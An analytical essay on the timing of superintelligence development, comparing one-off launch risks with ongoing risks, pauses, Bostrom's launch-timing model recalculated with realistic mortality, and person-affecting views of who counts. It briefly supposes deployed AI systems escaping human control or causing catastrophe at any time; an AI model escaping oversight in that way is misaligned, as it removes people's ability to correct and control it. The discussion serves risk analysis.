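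The standard AI example of a one-off risk is the launch of the first superintelligence. The launch may kill everyone, but if it doesn't, the danger from it is over. An ongoing risk lasts as long as the dangerous situation does, so the chance of catastrophe adds up over time. The usual example is asteroid strikes, and an AI example is a powerful system, already in wide use, that might escape human control on any given day.

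*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes the distinction between one-off "step" risks and ongoing "state" risks from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The paper treats the first superintelligence as a step risk. Total risk would probably stop rising afterwards, because either the catastrophe would have happened or the superintelligence could prevent all later ones.

The second possibility may be too hopeful. The invention of nuclear weapons was a single event, but it created a risk that has risen and fallen with world politics ever since. A successful AI launch could also create a lasting risk if people could later lose control of the system or criminals could steal a copy.

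The same policy can affect an ongoing risk very differently from a risk that comes with a launch. Suppose governments supervise AI companies so strictly for five years that no catastrophe can happen, and then stop. If the danger is an ongoing 1% a year, they have removed five years of it. If the danger is a 10% risk at launch, they have removed all of it if the launch comes in year three, but none if it comes in year eight. A five-year freeze on new systems, by contrast, would postpone the launch but would not reduce the risk from systems already in use.

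### Temporary and lasting cuts in an ongoing risk

Suppose people face Bostrom's background mortality of 2.5% a year and an AI catastrophe risk of another 1% a year. The two risks add, so life expectancy is 1/(0.025 + 0.01), or 28.6 years, instead of 40. Permanently removing the catastrophe risk therefore adds 11.4 years per person.

Now suppose a measure removes the risk for only *D* years. People face background mortality *m* during that time, and *m* plus the catastrophe risk *c* afterwards. They can expect to live

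(1 − e^(−*mD*)) / *m* + e^(−*mD*) / (*m* + *c*)

years. Subtracting the 1/(*m* + *c*) years they would have had anyway gives

gain = (1 − e^(−*mD*)) × [1/*m* − 1/(*m* + *c*)]

The term in square brackets is the 11.4 years that a lasting cut in risk gives, and the factor in front is the share of those years that a temporary cut gives. A delay gives the same share of the value of prevention, because removing an ongoing risk for ten years is the same as delaying its start by ten years.

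| Catastrophe risk removed for | Years gained per person | Share of the gain from a lasting cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.28 | 2.5% |
| 10 years | 2.5 | 22% |
| 20 years | 4.5 | 39% |
| 50 years | 8.2 | 71% |
| Good | 11.4 | 100% |

The one-year figure is easy to check. Cutting the risk for one year raises each person's chance of surviving that year by about one percentage point, and survivors have 28.6 years left on average, because the risk then returns. Multiplying the two gives 0.286 years per person, or slightly less after allowing for people who die of other causes during the year. Crediting each survivor with the full 40 years would overstate the gain by 40%, though that simplification made little difference at Lewis's much lower risk.

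Temporary cuts in risk look somewhat better when the calculation uses people's real ages. Using the 2026 life table, ten years without the risk would give roughly 30% of the gain from a lasting cut, because people alive today have the most life to lose in the first decade.

### Halving a launch risk or postponing it

Suppose instead that the world faces a single 10% risk in five years' time. About 88% of today's people would still be alive then in the constant-hazard model, with 40 years left on average, so the catastrophe would destroy 35.3 years per person now alive. A 10% chance of it costs 3.5 years. The effects of different measures are then:

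- Removing the risk adds 3.5 years per person.
- Halving it adds half of that, about 1.8 years.
- Postponing it by ten years, with no change in its size, adds 22% of 3.5, or about 0.8 years.

Halving a one-off risk has a lasting effect even if the measure behind it ends the day after the launch, since nobody runs that risk again. But this holds only if the danger ends with the launch. If AI kept posing a 1% risk every year afterwards, people who survived the launch would have 28.6 years left instead of 40, and halving the launch risk would add only 1.3 years.

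### When the risk comes back higher

A pause could also leave people facing a greater risk than before. In one scenario Bostrom describes, governments stop AI development but chips and algorithms keep improving, so companies could make explosive progress once the pause ends. People would also have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker systems.

For a one-off risk, a pause of *D* years multiplies the amount of life at stake by e^(−*mD*), so people are better off unless the risk rises by more than a factor of e^(*mD*). For a ten-year pause, that factor is 1.28, so a 10% risk can rise to 12.8% before the pause makes people worse off. At 12%, they still gain about 0.2 years each, but they lose 0.6 years at 15% and two years at 20%.

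When the risk is ongoing, a smaller increase after a pause is enough to cancel the benefit. If a pause removes a 1% yearly risk for ten years and the risk then returns at 1.45%, people gain nothing overall. If it returns at 2%, they lose 2.4 years each. The higher risk continues every year after the pause, so it can easily outweigh the ten years of safety.

These limits assume that AI wouldn't lengthen lives, and would usually be stricter if it did.

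### What a pause leaves behind

A real pause would probably affect both kinds of risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. At each moment, the hazard of catastrophe is

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*)

where *F* is how capable the best system is. The first term, *h*, is the ongoing danger of running that system. The second is the danger of moving on to stronger ones, and it grows with the speed of development. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both.

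Leaving safety knowledge aside, slower development adds to the total ongoing danger, because people spend longer with each dangerous system. It doesn't change the total danger from the steps, since developers still take every one. A pause stops the steps while it lasts, but they resume when it ends, and only what researchers have learned remains.

Gan illustrates this with a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Half of the danger is ongoing and half comes from the steps. In this model, a one-year pause at the start would raise the risk to 75.7% if nobody learned anything during it, because the first system would be in use for another year. With ordinary safety research, the same pause would lower the risk to 40%.

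The 40% is not evidence that pauses work, because Gan chose the speed of learning to make the model match the AI Futures Project's own estimate for a regime in which outside assessors check each company's risk. At that speed, learning removes 8.3% of all later hazard each month. But the comparison does show that all of the benefit comes from lasting knowledge and none from the year without new systems.

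How long the knowledge stays useful therefore matters a lot. If the pause also moves computing power from capability research to safety research, the risk falls to 15%. If half of what researchers know goes out of date between the weakest system and the strongest, the risk falls only to about 31%.

A further month of pause lowers the risk if

*m* × *A* > *w*

where *m* now stands for the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* for the hazard still ahead and *w* for the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start, the left side is 0.119 and the right side is 0.002, so waiting is an excellent bargain. By month 16 it no longer pays, because the current system is already dangerous and little of the journey remains to be made safer. A one-month halt just before the end would raise the total risk from 75% to about 86%.

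This is a serious problem for Bostrom's late pause, which assumes that a finished system is harmless until launch. In Gan's model, systems are already in use and can cause a catastrophe at any time. Gan does find that a later pause can be better if stronger systems make safety research three times as productive and early knowledge loses half its value. In that case, the best time to start a one-year pause is about nine months into the 18-month period, well before the most dangerous systems exist. Pausing later than that requires a way to keep a finished system secure.

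### Why permanence matters less to people now alive

Protection can help people alive today only until the last of them dies. Protection beyond that point could still be enormously valuable to later generations.

A simple model by Toby Ord shows how large the difference is. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses it to ask how much it is worth to reduce the risk of extinction when all future generations count. Each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is

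*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

which comes to four centuries if the risk is 20% per century.

Suppose people lower this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave all later risks alone. Their chance of getting through the century rises by *f* × *r*. Getting through it is worth the century itself plus the expected future after it, which together come to *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two gives

gain from a cut this century = *f* × *v*

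The risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk. Even removing the whole of this century's risk is worth only one extra century, and removing the risk for *N* centuries is worth *N* of them. A cut of the same proportion in every century is worth much more:

gain from a cut in all centuries = *f* / (1 − *f*) × *v* / *r*

The next table compares these results with the gains for people now alive. It spreads the 20% risk evenly over the century, at about 0.22% a year, and uses the same 2.5% background mortality as before.

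| Change to a 20% risk per century | Gain for humanity as a whole | Gain per person now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Halved this century only | Half a century | 1.5 years |
| Halved in every century | Five centuries | 1.7 years |
| Removed this century only | One century | 3.0 years |
| Removed for good | No limit | 3.3 years |

Making the halving of risk permanent multiplies its value to humanity by ten, but raises its value to people now alive by only about 8%. Even 8% is an overestimate, because too many of today's people are still alive after a century under the constant-hazard formula.

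The arithmetic is the same as for temporary cuts in an ongoing risk, except that humanity as a whole has no background mortality, so *m* in the earlier formula is set close to zero. Ten years of safety is then worth ten years, and lasting safety is worth an unlimited number of years.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, separates the risk in one period from the cumulative risk over many. If the risk per century is *r*, the cumulative risk over *N* centuries is

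1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

If the risk is 20% per century, the cumulative risk over ten centuries is 89.3%. Removing the first century's risk entirely lowers that only to 86.6%. People who count all future generations can therefore greatly reduce the risk in their own century and still hardly change humanity's long-run chances.

Thorstad uses the distinction to challenge Bostrom's 2013 claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. The claim assumes that humanity, if it avoids catastrophe, will live on Earth for a billion years. But even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires a risk below about two in a million in every century, around 100,000 times lower than many estimates of this century's risk. The seemingly tiny cut in cumulative risk therefore requires an enormous cut in the risk of each century, and people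 today can't control the risk in most of those centuries.

This objection barely applies when only people alive today count. Nearly all of them will be dead within a century, so this century's risk is almost all the risk they will ever face, and it is also the risk they have the best chance of changing.

Economists express the same point through discounting. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that a purely selfish person discounts the future by their death rate plus the risk of extinction. A family line of constant size discounts it by the extinction risk alone, because children replace the people who die. With an annual death rate of 2.5% and an annual extinction risk of 1%, a benefit 50 years from now counts for about 17% of its full value to the selfish person and about 60% to the family.

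Growiec and Prettner also argue that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it, since people who expect a shorter future have less reason to invest in it. This effect is smaller for people now alive. For humanity as a whole, taking one percentage point off the risk for one year is worth about a year if the risk is 1% a year, but only a tenth of a year if it is 10%. For a person now alive, the value falls less steeply, from 0.28 years to 0.08, because their future would not be very long even without the risk.

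The choice of whom to count can reverse the case for slowing down. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider a world in which the risk each year depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress then shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. If technology eventually makes the world safe, this lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, whereas stopping at a dangerous level makes one certain eventually. If the danger instead comes from the transitions between levels, bringing them forward changes only when the danger arrives. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the speed of progress that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

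Faster progress could lower the life expectancy of people now alive even if it made a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the risk would be 0.1% a year for the next 50 years, 1% a year for the following 50, and zero after that. Doubling the speed of progress would halve the length of both stages and cut the chance of a catastrophe ever happening from 42% to 24%. But leaving aside any medical benefits, it would lower the life expectancy of people now alive from 36.3 years to 35.8, because the dangerous stage would arrive while more of them were living. If the dangerous stage had already begun, doubling the speed would add almost three years to their life expectancy.

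The two groups also disagree about a pause that raises the risk slightly. If a ten-year pause raised the launch risk from 10% to 11%, people now alive would gain about half a year each. Someone who counted a long future after the launch would reject the pause, because an extra 1% chance of losing that future would outweigh the ten years gained.

### When other dangers continue during the wait

Bostrom cites Damon Binder's 2021 model as earlier work on the same timing problem from an impersonal perspective. The model combines the two kinds of risk. Launching superintelligence carries a one-off risk, which falls as researchers make it safer. Until the launch, humanity also faces an ongoing risk of extinction from all other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. A successful launch removes all of these dangers permanently.

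The aim is to maximise the chance that humanity both survives the wait and launches successfully. If *S*(*t*) is the chance of surviving until time *t*, and *P*(*t*) is the chance that a launch at that time succeeds, the quantity to maximise is *S*(*t*) × *P*(*t*). A background hazard of *λ* lowers *S* by a fraction *λ* each year, while safety work raises *P*. Waiting helps as long as *P* grows by a larger fraction than *S* shrinks, so the best date comes when

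*P*′(*t*) / *P*(*t*) = *λ*

In words, people should launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard. If the launch risk shrinks at a constant rate *r*, this happens when it reaches

*λ* / (*λ* + *r*)

The table assumes that researchers remove 10% of the remaining launch risk each year.

| Background hazard | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
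|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 1% a year | 8.7% | 7.9 years |
| 2.5% a year | 19% | 5 months |

The first row might describe humanity's risk of extinction from other causes. The last row uses Bostrom's figure for an individual's risk of dying, and it gives nearly the same answer as his own timing model. (His figures of 18.6% and eight months differ slightly because people can still die after a successful launch.) Most of the difference between a cautious launch at 1% and a hasty one at 19% therefore depends on whether the risk counted during the wait is human extinction or an individual's death. Humanity can survive decades of waiting because new people replace those who die, but many people alive today would die in that time.

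If the background hazard never falls towards zero, the model also implies that people should eventually launch the system, however dangerous it remains. Waiting forever would then mean certain extinction, so even a poor chance of success would be better. This assumes that only superintelligence can remove the background hazard. If better treaties or vaccines could do so, this argument for launching a dangerous system would no longer hold.

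Binder noticed that a government worried about its own survival would use a higher hazard than humanity as a whole should, and so would launch too early. He thought sharing safety techniques could therefore sometimes increase the danger. Suppose a new technique cuts the launch risk from 12% to 6%. A government that feared a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch immediately, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was below 1%. But without the technique, it would have launched about three years later, at a risk of 8.7%. Sharing the technique makes matters worse only if someone more careful would otherwise have taken charge during those three years.

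## How soon people would die anyway, and how long they might live

Few assumptions in Bostrom's timing model affect the best launch date more than people's annual risk of dying while they wait. He set this risk at 2.5% to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, although only about 0.77% of the world's people die each year.

A hazard of 2.5% a year is roughly that of a 70-year-old, but the model applies it to everyone, including children. A real population's death rate is a poor guide to how long its members will live. Life expectancy is 79.6 years for Europeans and 64.4 for Africans, according to *All countries*, from the French demographic institute INED. Yet 11.4 of every 1,000 Europeans die each year, compared with 7.5 of every 1,000 Africans, because Europe's population is much older.

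### The best wait with realistic death rates

The model needs only one change to allow for ageing. Let *h*(*t*) be the hazard at time *t* for people alive today, *S*(*t*) the share of them still living, and *p*(*t*) the risk of a launch at that time. Their life expectancy if the launch happens at *t* is

*E*(*t*) = ∫ *S*(*s*) d*s* (from 0 to *t*) + *S*(*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)) / *m*₁

As before, *m*₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Each year, *S* shrinks by a fraction *h*(*t*) and the launch risk shrinks by a fraction *r*, so

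*E*′(*t*) = *S*(*t*) × [1 − *h*(*t*)(1 − *p*(*t*)) / *m*₁ + *r* × *p*(*t*) / *m*₁]

Setting this to zero gives the risk at which to launch:

*p*(*t*) = (*h*(*t*) − *m*₁) / (*h*(*t*) + *r*)

This is Bostrom's rule with the hazard on the launch date in place of his constant hazard. The rule depends on how fast people are dying at the time of the decision. It doesn't use how long they would have lived without AI, because a successful launch replaces whatever life they had left with 1,400 years. Choosing a hazard to match a 40-year life expectancy therefore fits a quantity that the rule doesn't use.

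Based on the 2026 life table and the age groups in Visic, the realistic hazard for people alive today averages 0.8% a year over the next five years. It reaches about 1.0% after ten years, 1.4% after 20 and 1.8% after 30. It doesn't reach 2.5% for about 42 years.

The waits for realistic mortality in the next table are new calculations from these data, not Bostrom's results.

| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk | Best wait, constant 2.5% hazard | Best wait, realistic mortality | Risk at launch, realistic mortality |
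|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | None | None | 20% |
| 1% | 50% | None | 9 years | 46% |
| 1% | 80% | 14.3 years | 28 years | 60% |
| 10% | 20% | 8.1 months | 9.0 years | 7.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 15.7 years | 9.6% |
| 10% | 80% | 13.8 years | 19.2 years | 10.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.5 years | 1.1% |
| 50% | 80% | 4.6 years | 6.1 years | 1.2% |

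With a 20% starting risk and 10% safety progress a year, the best wait grows from eight months to nine years. When the calculation uses real ages, people can expect 1,120 years of life with an immediate launch, 1,135 with the eight-month wait and 1,206 with the nine-year wait. The exact date still isn't important, since waits of five and 15 years give 1,192 and 1,182.

If the risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice is to launch at once, even with the correction.

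Discounting later years at 3% changes the best wait less than the choice of hazard does. For the same 20% risk, discounting lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years at the 2.5% hazard, and from nine years to about 10.6 with realistic mortality. If people also expect life after success to be twice as good, the best wait falls to about 2.3 years with realistic mortality and to zero at the 2.5% hazard. Someone who expects superintelligence to make life much better very soon can therefore accept the correction for realistic mortality and still want to hurry.

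The late pause also becomes longer. For a system that is available now and carries a 50% risk, the best pause under Bostrom's more cautious assumptions was 1.3 years. With realistic mortality and the other assumptions unchanged, the best pause is about six years, and the risk at launch falls from 26% to about 20%.

Bostrom's paper doesn't make this correction. He recognises that death rates differ between people and that the old have more reason to hurry, and one of his models lets the hazard change when AGI arrives, but the starting hazard is always 2.5%. One reader complained that Bostrom had confused concern for everyone alive with the outlook of a person over 60 who might have cancer, which is a fairly accurate description of the hazard. Bostrom sensibly advises readers not to fixate on his specific numbers, but this one changes his general advice, because most of his short waits for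 moderate risks come from assuming that people die about three times as fast as they really do.

### How many people alive today will die in the coming decades

A similar error appeared in the argument about slowing down AI for the sake of people alive today. Oliver Habryka supported his side with a table from ChatGPT of how many of them would die over the next 50 years. According to that table, 49% would be dead within 30 years.

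UN projections, listed by year in Statistics Times, rule this out. The projected deaths include those of people born after 2025, so adding up the yearly totals gives an upper limit on deaths among people alive in 2025. The table compares these limits with the chatbot's figures and with the 2026 life table.

| Years from now | Chatbot's table | Upper limit from UN projections | 2026 life table |
|---|---|---|---|
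| 10 | 8% | 8% (0.67 billion) | 8% |
| 20 | 25% | 18% (1.47 billion) | 18% |
| 30 | 49% | 29% (2.38 billion) | 30% |
| 40 | 74% | 41% (3.40 billion) | 43% |
| 50 | 86% | 55% (4.49 billion) | 57% |

The life table slightly exceeds the UN limits in later decades because it keeps death rates at their 2026 level, while the UN expects them to fall at most ages. Between 0.1 and 0.2 billion of the deaths in the first 30 years of the UN's projection would be of people not yet born. Without those deaths, the projection implies that about 27% of people alive in 2025 would die by the end of 2054.

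The chatbot's table also conflicts with UN projections. It shows 2.1 billion of the people alive today dying between 2055 and 2065, an average of 210 million a year. The UN projects at most 123 million deaths in any year this century, including deaths of people born later.

Habryka used the table to show what follows from caring only about people alive today, a view he doesn't recommend. He said that most of them would already have died if building AGI took more than 50 years, which is still true, but only barely. He also said that someone with this view should accept a 50% chance of extinction if success would extend people's lives by more than about 35 years. People actually have an average of 45 years left, so success would have to add more than 45 years.

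The error matters most for waits of 20 to 40 years. Suppose people can launch now at some risk, or wait 30 years and launch with no risk. With 1,400 years at stake, waiting gives them more life only if the present risk is above 47% using the chatbot's death rates, or above 28% using the 2026 life table.

### How much life a successful launch would add

The other half of the calculation is how long people would live after success. A ten-year delay with no safety progress shows how much extra life it takes to turn the delay from a gain into a loss. Let *p* be the risk of the launch and *B* the number of extra years that success would give each person still alive. If the launch was going to fail, the delay gives people 80 billion life-years they would otherwise have lost. If it was going to succeed, the 0.68 billion people who die during the delay each lose *B* years. The expected effect in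 billions of life-years is

80 × *p* − 0.68 × (1 − *p*) × *B*

which is zero when

*B* ≈ 117 × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The figure of 117 is the number of life-years people live during the delay for each person who dies. At a constant hazard of 2.5%, it would be 40, so the same delay would stop being worthwhile at about a third of the benefit.

| Risk, unchanged by the delay | Extra years at which the delay stops being worthwhile, realistic mortality | The same, constant 2.5% hazard |
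|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 13 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 29 | 10 |
| 50% | 117 | 40 |
| 90% | 1,060 | 360 |

At a 20% risk of catastrophe, delaying superintelligence by a decade without reducing that risk benefits people alive today if superintelligence would give them 20 extra years each, but harms them if it would give them 60.

The next table also accounts for safety work. In the last two columns, the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

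| Result of success | A ten-year delay with no safety progress is worthwhile if the risk is above | Best wait with safety progress | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal lifespans | 0% | No launch | – |
| 20 extra years each | 15% | 16.5 years | 3.5% |
| 60 extra years each | 34% | 12.4 years | 5.4% |
| 1,400 years each | 92% | 9.0 years | 7.8% |

In the first row, a launch could only shorten people's lives, so anyone who favours it needs another reason, such as wealth or better health. In the other rows, once the risk of catastrophe is falling, the number of extra years affects the launch date less than one might expect. Going from 20 extra years to 1,400 brings the launch forward by seven and a half years. With 1,400 extra years, replacing a realistic death rate with 2.5% brings it forward by more than eight years.

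This happens because a larger benefit makes both a death during the wait and a failed launch a greater loss. People who disagree about whether AI could defeat ageing might therefore agree on roughly when to launch, provided they agree about the risk and how fast it is falling. Without safety progress, they would disagree about whether to wait at all.

### Trials, rollout and the speed of medical progress

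In the models, a successful launch transforms medicine immediately. As with Barnett's pause, a lag before cures reach people is a reason to launch earlier. If cures reached everyone ten years after the launch and 1,400 years were at stake, the best wait would fall from nine years to just under seven, and the risk at launch would rise to almost 10%.

The history of world mortality suggests the lag would be long unless superintelligence changed how medicine is delivered as well as what it can do. While vaccines and antibiotics were spreading around the world, the global death rate fell from 19.4 per 1,000 people in 1950 to 13.0 in 1970, and took until 1987 to halve, according to UN figures. The comparison is rough because changes in the age of the population also affect the death rate.

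Trials would take time too, particularly for treatments against ageing. Of 10,000 people aged between 30 and 60, only about 40 die in a year. A treatment that halved their death rate would prevent about 20 deaths a year, so researchers would need very large trials or many years to measure the effect on deaths. They could get results sooner by testing older people or measuring signs of ageing in the body, but nobody could confirm within a few years that a treatment would keep people alive for centuries.

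The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a health research centre at the University of Washington, forecasts in *Health forecasting* that global life expectancy will rise by only 8.6 years for men and 7.4 for women by 2100, or roughly a tenth of a year per year. Gaining 20 extra years from AI would be more than twice the increase expected for the rest of the century.

Global death statistics can't yet show whether AI has begun to change how soon people die. Our World in Data's *Number of deaths* (2024) gives UN estimates only up to 2023, and Our World in Data expects to update it next in July 2027. The UN's figures for 2025 and 2026 are projections made in 2024, so they would be the same whether or not AI was saving lives in hospitals today. An AI tool that improves diagnosis or finds a promising drug doesn't lower mortality until patients get better treatment because of it.

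Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, but he expects far more from superintelligence, including treatments that restore old people to youthful health. The case for hurrying therefore depends on superintelligence being able to do much more for medicine than the AI systems available before its launch. If controlled systems could provide much of the benefit first, people would lose less by waiting.

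### Extending life without superintelligence

Some opponents of rapid AI development want to fund longevity research directly. In the discussion with Habryka, one of them estimated that the AI industry was spending about $200 billion a year on research, while biomedical longevity research received far less than $10 billion. He proposed spending the $200 billion on longevity instead, which he said would carry virtually no risk of extinction.

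Habryka guessed that AGI would still be the better investment for someone who wanted only to extend life, because humanity isn't very good at turning money into medical progress on demand. The slow gains in the IHME forecast give his guess some support, but this evidence isn't conclusive because nobody has spent anything like $200 billion a year on fighting ageing. The money also isn't available for ageing research, since investors put it into AI hoping for profits that have little to do with longevity.

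Direct research on ageing could change the decision even if it were slower than superintelligence. If ordinary medicine were certain to defeat ageing in 30 years, 70% of people alive today would live to benefit. On the 2026 life table, 88% of today's 30-year-olds would still be alive, but only 22% of today's 60-year-olds. People could expect about 1,005 years of life on average, including the years before the cure, without ever launching superintelligence. The table shows how this changes the highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching.

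| Chance that ordinary medicine defeats ageing in 30 years | Life expectancy without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 years | 97% |
| 10% | 141 years | 90% |
| 50% | 525 years | 62% |
| 100% | 1,005 years | 28% |

Each ten-point increase in the chance of a breakthrough from ordinary medicine lowers the limit by about seven points. One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that he doesn't estimate this chance, although he models safety progress in great detail and admits that a breakthrough could push the best launch date back considerably. The objection is fair, because even a 10% chance triples life expectancy without superintelligence. But the limit stays very high unless the chance is large, so a small chance of a breakthrough is a weak argument for delay on its own.

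### When death rates change during the wait

Bostrom's pauses lengthen when fewer people are dying because, under the rule for the launch risk, the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile falls as *h*(*t*) falls. If the hazard before launch were already as low as 1/1,400, that risk would be zero. People would have no reason to launch in order to live longer, and could wait for safety work to remove all the danger.

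If the risk starts at 20% and safety progress is 10% a year, the best wait is nine years. Halving death rates at every age from today would lengthen it to about 12 years, and doubling them would shorten it to about five.

People would still have other reasons to launch even if hardly anyone was dying. Suppose they discount later years at 3%, expect life after success to be twice as good, and have a 1/1,400 chance of dying each year before launch. They should then launch when the risk of catastrophe falls to about 11%, which takes a little over five years if it starts at 20%. In Bostrom's fuller models, people facing very high risks wait much longer if they discount at only 1.5%, because the distant years that a failed launch would destroy count for more.

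People could decide to delay a launch because they expect better medicine, even before it arrives. Bostrom imagines that they become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then choose to launch in 50 years instead of soon, because he calculates that they would be no more likely to die during that wait than during a ten-year wait at present. In his model, five years at today's risk of death and 45 years at a tenth of it add up to the risk of 9.5 ordinary years.

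Many more people would die during the wait if the calculation used people's real ages. Slower ageing would keep people close to their current age, so a 75-year-old would still face about a 75-year-old's chance of dying every year. About a quarter of people alive today would die during the 50 years, as many as would die in about 26 years at present rates. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people should launch after about ten years, hardly later than without the breakthrough. To justify a much longer wait at that pace of safety work, medicine would have to make old people healthy again as well as slow everyone else's ageing.

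Death rates could also rise. Bostrom thinks that a dramatic change in mortality around the time AGI becomes possible would more likely be for the worse, since AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons or help start a major war. During the COVID-19 pandemic, world deaths rose from 58.4 million in 2019 to 69.7 million in 2021. This 19% increase in two years was faster than any reduction medicine has achieved in recent decades.

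Higher death rates favour launching superintelligence earlier only if it would remove the cause of the deaths and the launch is no more dangerous than before. A war that doubled death rates might also interrupt safety research or make governments less careful. If safety progress stopped altogether, people with 1,400 years of life at stake should launch at once at almost any risk. If the war also made a launch riskier, but researchers could bring the risk back down after a truce, people would do better to wait until then.

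## Who is counted when the catastrophe comes later

About 132 million people are born each year and 63.6 million die, so a delay changes who is alive when the catastrophe comes. If it moved from 2026 to 2037, about 0.8 billion of today's people would already have died of other causes, and about 1.5 billion people who don't exist yet would be among the victims. There are three obvious ways to count the loss:

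1. People alive both now and when the catastrophe comes.
2. Everyone alive when it comes.
3. Everyone alive when it comes, plus all the descendants they would have had.

Someone who cares only about people alive today has to use the first count, which leaves out a child born in 2027 and killed at ten. One participant in the debate about slowing AI guessed that this would be the least common of the three views.

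The table combines the 2026 life table with UN projections from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) and Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). All figures are in billions, and the last two columns show how much life people get before the catastrophe.

| Year of catastrophe | People alive now and then | Everyone alive then | Life-years today's people live first | Life-years everyone lives first |
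|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2037 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 88 | 95 |
| 2058 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 226 | 295 |
| 2086 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 340 | 580 |

The pattern also holds in the US Census Bureau's projections. *World Population Day* (2026) projects that the population will reach 9 and 10 billion about two years later than the UN projects, and will peak at 10.6 billion in 2092.

If we count descendants, the loss depends almost entirely on how long humanity would otherwise last. Suppose births continued at 130 million a year for another 1,000 years. Extinction now would prevent 130 billion births, and delaying it by 11 years would reduce that number by only about 1%.

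### More deaths but more life

Moving the catastrophe from 2026 to 2037 raises the number of people it kills by 0.7 billion. It also slightly raises the number of life-years lost, from 372 billion to about 385 billion, because so many of the extra victims are small children. A delay from the mid-2080s to 2100 would lower the death toll, since the UN expects the population to shrink by about 0.1 billion over that period. Both delays give everyone alive more time, but judging them by the size of the disaster would mean rejecting the first and approving the second.

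The problem is that the list of people counted changes between 2026 and 2037. A fixed list would contain everyone alive now and everyone who would be born by 2037. If the catastrophe came in 2026, people alive now would lose 372 billion life-years, and the others would lose their whole lives, which adds about 107 billion. If it came in 2037, everyone on the list together would lose about 385 billion. The delay reduces the loss by roughly 95 billion life-years, the amount of life people live in between, and nobody on the list gets less life because of it.

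Someone who thinks that people lose nothing by never being born can leave out those born during the delay. For a delay of about a decade, this lowers the total only slightly, from 95 billion life-years to 88 billion, because the newcomers live about five years each before the catastrophe. Leaving them out matters much more if the delay lasts 60 years, since they would live about 240 billion of the 580 billion life-years.

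Some people feel that it is worse to let a child be born and then kill her than to cause her not to be born. For them, the deaths of the 1.5 billion children count against postponing a catastrophe that is certain to come. But an earlier catastrophe would avoid those deaths only by killing 8.3 billion other people sooner, which seems worse.

### A bomb with a thousand-year timer

Lewis's estimate of the cost of a life-year covered the risk in a single year, but he also asked what happens to such estimates when the danger is further off. He imagines a bomb with a timer set for 1,000 years. If only people alive today matter, planting it harms nobody. Most people would disagree, including many who don't think we have a duty to create more happy people.

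Lewis therefore separates people who exist now from people who will exist whatever anyone chooses. Counting the second group is enough to condemn the bomb, because it will kill the people alive in 1,000 years. This view still gives no weight to the descendants those people might have had, so it doesn't lead to the enormous numbers that come from counting all future generations.

The two views agree about the value of delaying a catastrophe that would otherwise happen immediately, since nobody born later would exist without the delay. They differ when the original date is further off. Postponing a catastrophe from 2037 to 2047 gives people now alive about 71 billion life-years. Including children born before 2037, who exist with or without the delay, raises the gain to about 85 billion. If the original date is 2058, a ten-year delay gives people now alive about 51 billion life-years, and including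 everyone born by then raises the gain to about 95 billion.

Someone who counts only people alive today should care much more about dangers in the next decade or two than about later ones. As Lewis notes, the same spending on safety achieves less by this count if it comes ten years later. Someone who also counts future people who will exist regardless has no such reason to favour the near future, although an older population would have fewer years per person to lose.

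The weak point of the broader view is the word "anyway". A big policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. In *A good exit*, a paper about how the human species should end, Handfield estimates that after about 100 years, any policy decision will probably have produced an entirely different set of people. If planting the bomb has even small side effects, perhaps none of its victims would have existed had it not been planted, and on a strict reading the bomb harms no one.

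A looser reading of the person-affecting view counts whoever is alive at the time, provided that somebody would have been alive then either way. This gives the right answer about the bomb, but it loses the view's original appeal, which was its concern with how things go for particular people. The same problem applies to a worldwide pause in AI, which would affect so many jobs and investments that it would soon change who was born.

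### Whether it matters when humanity ends

Handfield points out that, according to well-established physics, the universe will be habitable for only a limited time, so humanity will eventually die out even if it avoids extinction now.

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that it doesn't matter, from an impersonal point of view, exactly when humanity goes extinct. Some generation has to be the last, and its members will see their hopes and projects cut short whether they live in this century or a much later one. Handfield quotes Lenman's line that the timing of these evils "makes no very obvious difference" from that standpoint. Lenman thinks people have good reasons to want successors, but personal ones. He compares the dismay people feel at the thought of imminent extinction to that of a couple who planned to have children and find that they can't.

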